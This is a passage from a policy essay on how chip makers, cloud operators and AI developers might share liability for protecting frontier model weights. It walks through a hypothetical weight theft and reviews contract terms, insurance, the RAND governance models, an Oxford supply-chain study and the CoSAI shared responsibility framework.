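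Only the neocloud can install the patch, and doing so means shutting down the chips for eight hours. It decides to wait three weeks for its next planned maintenance. In the second week, an attacker steals the developer's weights, which are worth $500 million to the developer.

The neocloud is responsible under the test of control, because only it could install the patch. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI*, a blog post from a cloud operator, also holds the provider responsible for securing rented hardware.

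The chip maker looks worse by the test of knowledge, because for six weeks it was the only one of the three that knew about the flaw. It could have privately told its customers to switch off the diagnostic feature, even though announcing the details before a patch existed would have helped attackers.

The developer could have taken the cheapest precaution, switching off a feature it didn't use, at almost no cost. But it had no idea that this feature mattered more than hundreds of others. The cheapest way to prevent the theft was therefore for the chip maker to warn the developer, which could then have switched the feature off in a minute. Calabresi's principle works badly when the company with the cheapest fix needs information that another company has.

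It is also unclear how to divide responsibility by profit, because the chip maker earned money on the chips, the developer hoped to earn far more from the model, and the neocloud saved money by waiting.

The neocloud deserves the largest share of the blame here, because it knew about the danger and chose to wait. If the theft had happened a month earlier, the neocloud would have had nothing to install, and most of the blame would belong to the chip maker.

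### What contracts can do

A contract can change whether the neocloud saves money by waiting. If the chance of a theft during the three weeks is 1 in 2,000, the expected loss is $500 million ÷ 2,000, or $250,000. Shutting down at once would cost the neocloud 2,000 × $3 × 8, or $48,000, in lost rent, so by Hand's formula it should patch immediately.

But cloud contracts usually contain a liability cap, which limits how much one side can owe the other. A common cap is the fees from the previous 12 months, which would be about $52.6 million here. That cap reduces the neocloud's own expected loss to about $26,000, so waiting is cheaper for the neocloud, though much more expensive overall. Waiting would stop being cheaper for the neocloud only if the cap exceeded $96 million. Many contracts also exclude lost profits, which could make up most of the value of stolen weights.

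Raising the liability cap helps only if the neocloud could pay the damages. A better term would penalise the delay itself. If the contract required urgent patches within three days and took $50,000 off the bill for a missed deadline, the neocloud would lose more by waiting than by patching. The developer wouldn't have to prove that the delay caused a theft. Cloud contracts already give similar credits for outages.

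The developer also needs a right to audit its suppliers, because their promises are weak evidence that they are secure. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Defense Department wrote cybersecurity duties into its contracts but let contractors confirm their own compliance. A 2019 audit of a sample of contractors found basic gaps, including missing multifactor authentication. The department now requires independent assessments of many contractors. A developer that relies on its suppliers' answers to a questionnaire should expect similar gaps.

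Flaws and breaches need separate reporting deadlines. The neocloud could promise to tell the developer within 24 hours of suspecting a breach. The deadline should run from suspicion because a full investigation can take weeks, as OpenAI learned from Mixpanel's breach. The chip maker could promise to tell operators about a workaround for a flaw as soon as it has one. The EU's duty to report flaws wouldn't ensure this, because it covers only flaws that attackers already exploit.

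But the developer's contract with the neocloud does not bind the chip maker. The neocloud would have to demand the same promise from the company that built its servers, which would have to demand it from the chip maker. Lawyers call these flow-down terms. The protection they give is limited by the weakest contract in the chain, and they don't bind the volunteers who maintain free software.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from certain events, often lawsuits by outsiders. If someone used the stolen model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued the developer, an indemnity might require the neocloud to pay the developer's losses. But the developer could recover only as much as the neocloud's assets and insurance would cover.

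Insurance can make more money available to cover losses, and insurers can charge less to companies that patch quickly. Frontier models are difficult to insure because nobody has much experience pricing the risk of stolen weights, and many cyber policies exclude some attacks by states. A payout also cannot get the weights back, so insurance suits the developer's financial losses better than the danger to the public.

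### Small suppliers and dominant ones

A company can't pay more than it has. If the neocloud's assets and insurance total $30 million, it would pay no more for a $500 million loss than for a $30 million one. Making it liable for the full $500 million would therefore give it little more reason to be careful. Inspections and required insurance would do more, because they take effect before a loss occurs.

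Small suppliers also struggle to meet security requirements. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see US rules on classified information and defence cybersecurity as serious barriers. They often have no security team, and some give up defence work. If every developer demanded protection against state-backed hackers from every supplier, some small suppliers would leave the market, and developers would depend even more on a few large companies.

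The US government offers small contractors free advice and training where it can't relax the requirements. Large developers could do something similar by paying for a supplier's security assessment or lending it engineers, which would cost little compared with losing a frontier model.

An open-source maintainer can take on even less responsibility. A volunteer controls the account that publishes a package, so it is reasonable to ask for basic care with passwords. But the volunteer may earn nothing from the package and have no idea that a frontier developer uses it. The developer chose the package, profits from it and can afford to check it. The developer should therefore treat the package as its own code, and could help pay for the maintainer's security.

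A developer has little bargaining power with a dominant chip maker. It can threaten to leave a neocloud, but the same threat is hardly credible against a chip maker with so few rivals. When chips are scarce, the chip maker can sell them to another buyer who accepts its standard terms.

Large cloud operators and governments have more influence over chip makers because they buy chips directly and in bulk. Buyers could also ask for the same security features through an industry standard, which carries less legal risk than a joint refusal to buy. But buyers are unlikely to get much through contracts alone from a chip maker that doesn't depend on any one customer, so regulation can add more to that relationship than to the one between a developer and a neocloud.

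### RAND's four models

A common standard would give every customer some protection without separate negotiations. Mitch and colleagues outline four ways to strengthen security at frontier developers. They studied seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Their proposals are informed but untested. Few of the interviewees worked at AI developers, and there was too little public data to show which of the seven regimes produced the best security.

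In the strictest approach, Congress would pass a law, and an institute in the Commerce Department would set and enforce security standards. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would face inspections and test attacks by government hackers. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million. Suppliers would be affected indirectly, because developers would have to assess weaknesses in their supply chains and submit plans for meeting the standards.

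Mitch and colleagues expect this model to provide the most security but cost industry the most. It would also need enough enforcement staff. The number of investigators enforcing US health-data rules fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while reported incidents rose substantially.

Another model would apply only to developers that want to sell to the federal government. The White House budget office (OMB) would set the policy. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, would write the detailed requirements, and accredited private assessors would check that developers meet them. A developer that failed to fix problems could lose its approval. Cloud operators that serve agencies already go through FedRAMP, so this model would cover them better than chip makers. Delays are a risk. Some agencies have used unapproved cloud services because FedRAMP took too long.

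The RAND model would build on the general software-security requirement that OMB withdrew in January 2026. OMB's withdrawal memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), makes each agency head "ultimately responsible" for the security of products on the agency's network. OMB could still adopt the RAND model, but it would first have to reverse the withdrawal.

Under industry certification, a consortium of developers and security experts would write the standards. Accredited outside auditors would check members, and the consortium would publish the results and could withdraw certificates. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow the rules. The proposal is aimed at developers, so it would cover suppliers only through what the standards required of their customers.

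An AI consortium could go further by certifying cloud operators and chip makers, following the example of the payment-card industry. That industry's security standard applies to merchants, banks and payment processors alike, because one careless company can expose everyone's card data. But certificates can be unreliable. Researchers found that some scanning tools used for the card standard missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses passed.

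The loosest model is self-regulation with government support. Each developer would choose and check its own security practices, and the government would help with technical standards, intelligence about attackers, test attacks and staff vetting. Mitch and colleagues also suggest a group for sharing information about the AI supply chain, with hardware vendors and service providers as members. In the invented case, the chip maker could have sent a private warning through such a group. The group would be cheap and worth having under the other models too.

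All four models concentrate on the developer. In the invented case, an inspector who visited only the developer would miss the neocloud's unpatched machines. A government standard would work better if it also applied directly to any data centre that holds the weights of a high-risk model.

### Gaps found in Oxford's study

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examines how organisations that use AI see these problems. For the paper, Plexal, a British innovation company, and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, held a workshop with 17 people from 10 organisations in September 2025, and reviewed existing research.

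The study reports that 78% of its 18 survey participants had only limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain, and that 28% had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. These percentages correspond to 14 and 5 people. Their organisations included Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and the Oxford centre itself, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia. The study is therefore more useful for identifying gaps than for estimating how common they are at frontier developers.

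Plexal and GCSCC list 11 "grey zones" where control or accountability is unclear. For example, several teams or vendors may maintain the tools that build a company's software, and those tools often download updates automatically. Organisations may also share data, models or computers without agreeing on how to manage the risks together, which complicates their response to an incident. Plexal and GCSCC found that providers and users of AI share little of the risk. They call for clearly defining who is accountable for each component, possibly with roles for insurance and regulation, but don't propose how to divide that accountability.

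### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has tried to provide such a definition. Its founding members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, according to Cisco's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)*. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), approved on 26 May, divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. It also defines eight roles, such as data provider, model provider and platform provider. Under the framework, each component should have "exactly one accountable party", although others may do some of the work.

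CoSAI gives the example of an attacker who tricks a company's chatbot into revealing customers' personal data. The model provider is responsible for how easily attackers can trick the model and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' systems apart, and the application developer for checking inputs and restricting the chatbot's access to data. The company that uses the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data the chatbot may access. Investigators can then ask which of these controls failed and who has to fix each one.

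In the hypothetical case, the neocloud would be accountable for the computing infrastructure, and so presumably for the late patch. But nobody would be accountable for the six weeks of silence, because none of CoSAI's eight roles belongs to a chip maker. This is surprising, since Intel and Nvidia helped found the group.

The framework is also unclear about customers that rent bare machines. Its summary table marks the platform layer as both "provider-managed" and "customer-owned". A more detailed table assigns responsibility for hardware to the provider and software to the customer, but firmware that comes with a driver could be either party's responsibility.

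CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to laws and contracts. It advises companies to include these terms in the agreements between layers, and to ask vendors for evidence such as audit reports and the results of test attacks. The framework could help a developer and a neocloud agree on who installs patches, but they would still have to negotiate what happens if one of them fails to do its part.

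### The objection that nobody ends up responsible

Sharing responsibility can weaken it. In the invented case, the chip maker could count on the neocloud to patch quickly, the neocloud could count on the developer to switch off unused features, and the developer could count on both. Afterwards, each could truthfully blame the others. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model.

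CoSAI names one accountable party for each component. This works well for a task such as installing a patch, where everyone can see whether it happened, but less well when the outcome depends on several companies at once. For the most independent AI agents, CoSAI itself goes back to "shared accountability" between the company that provides the agent platform and the one that builds the application. Naming one party can also put the burden on the company with the least bargaining power, even if a larger company could have prevented the harm more easily.

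Another option is to let victims recover their full loss from any company at fault and leave the companies to divide the bill, as the EU's product-liability rules do for some harms. Victims then don't have to work out which company failed, and each company has a reason to watch the others. But the richest company may have to pay for a bankrupt supplier's mistakes, so large companies might avoid small suppliers.

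By default, the developer should be liable first for harm to outsiders, then recover what it can from its suppliers. It decided to build the model, chose who would store it and can negotiate with at least some of those companies, while a hospital attacked with stolen weights can do none of this. A supplier that hid a flaw or ignored a warning should also be directly liable to the victims, because otherwise a chip maker with no contract with the developer might never have to pay.

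More than one company can check for a problem, even if only one is accountable for it. A neocloud and a developer can both watch for data theft, as long as they have agreed who takes charge when an alarm goes off.

| Task | Control | Knowledge | Lowest cost | Profit | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The operator patches its machines; the developer limits access to the weights | The chip maker warns of flaws it knows about | Whoever has the cheapest fix applies it, once warned | Large developers help pay for small suppliers' security | Each company secures what it controls, and the chip maker shares workarounds early |
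| Detection | Each company watches its own systems | Companies share warning signs and logs | The operator watches buildings and networks; the developer watches requests for its keys | The developer pays for any extra monitoring it wants | Both watch, and one takes charge of the response |
| Reporting | The company whose system failed gives the details | Whoever learns of the danger first tells the others | A private warning costs little | Fear of losing sales doesn't excuse a delay | Whoever learns first reports, even before the cause is clear |
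| Payment | A company's share grows with its control over the part that failed | A company that ignored a known danger pays more | The company that skipped a cheap precaution pays more | The developer compensates outsiders first | The developer pays outsiders, then recovers from suppliers according to their fault |
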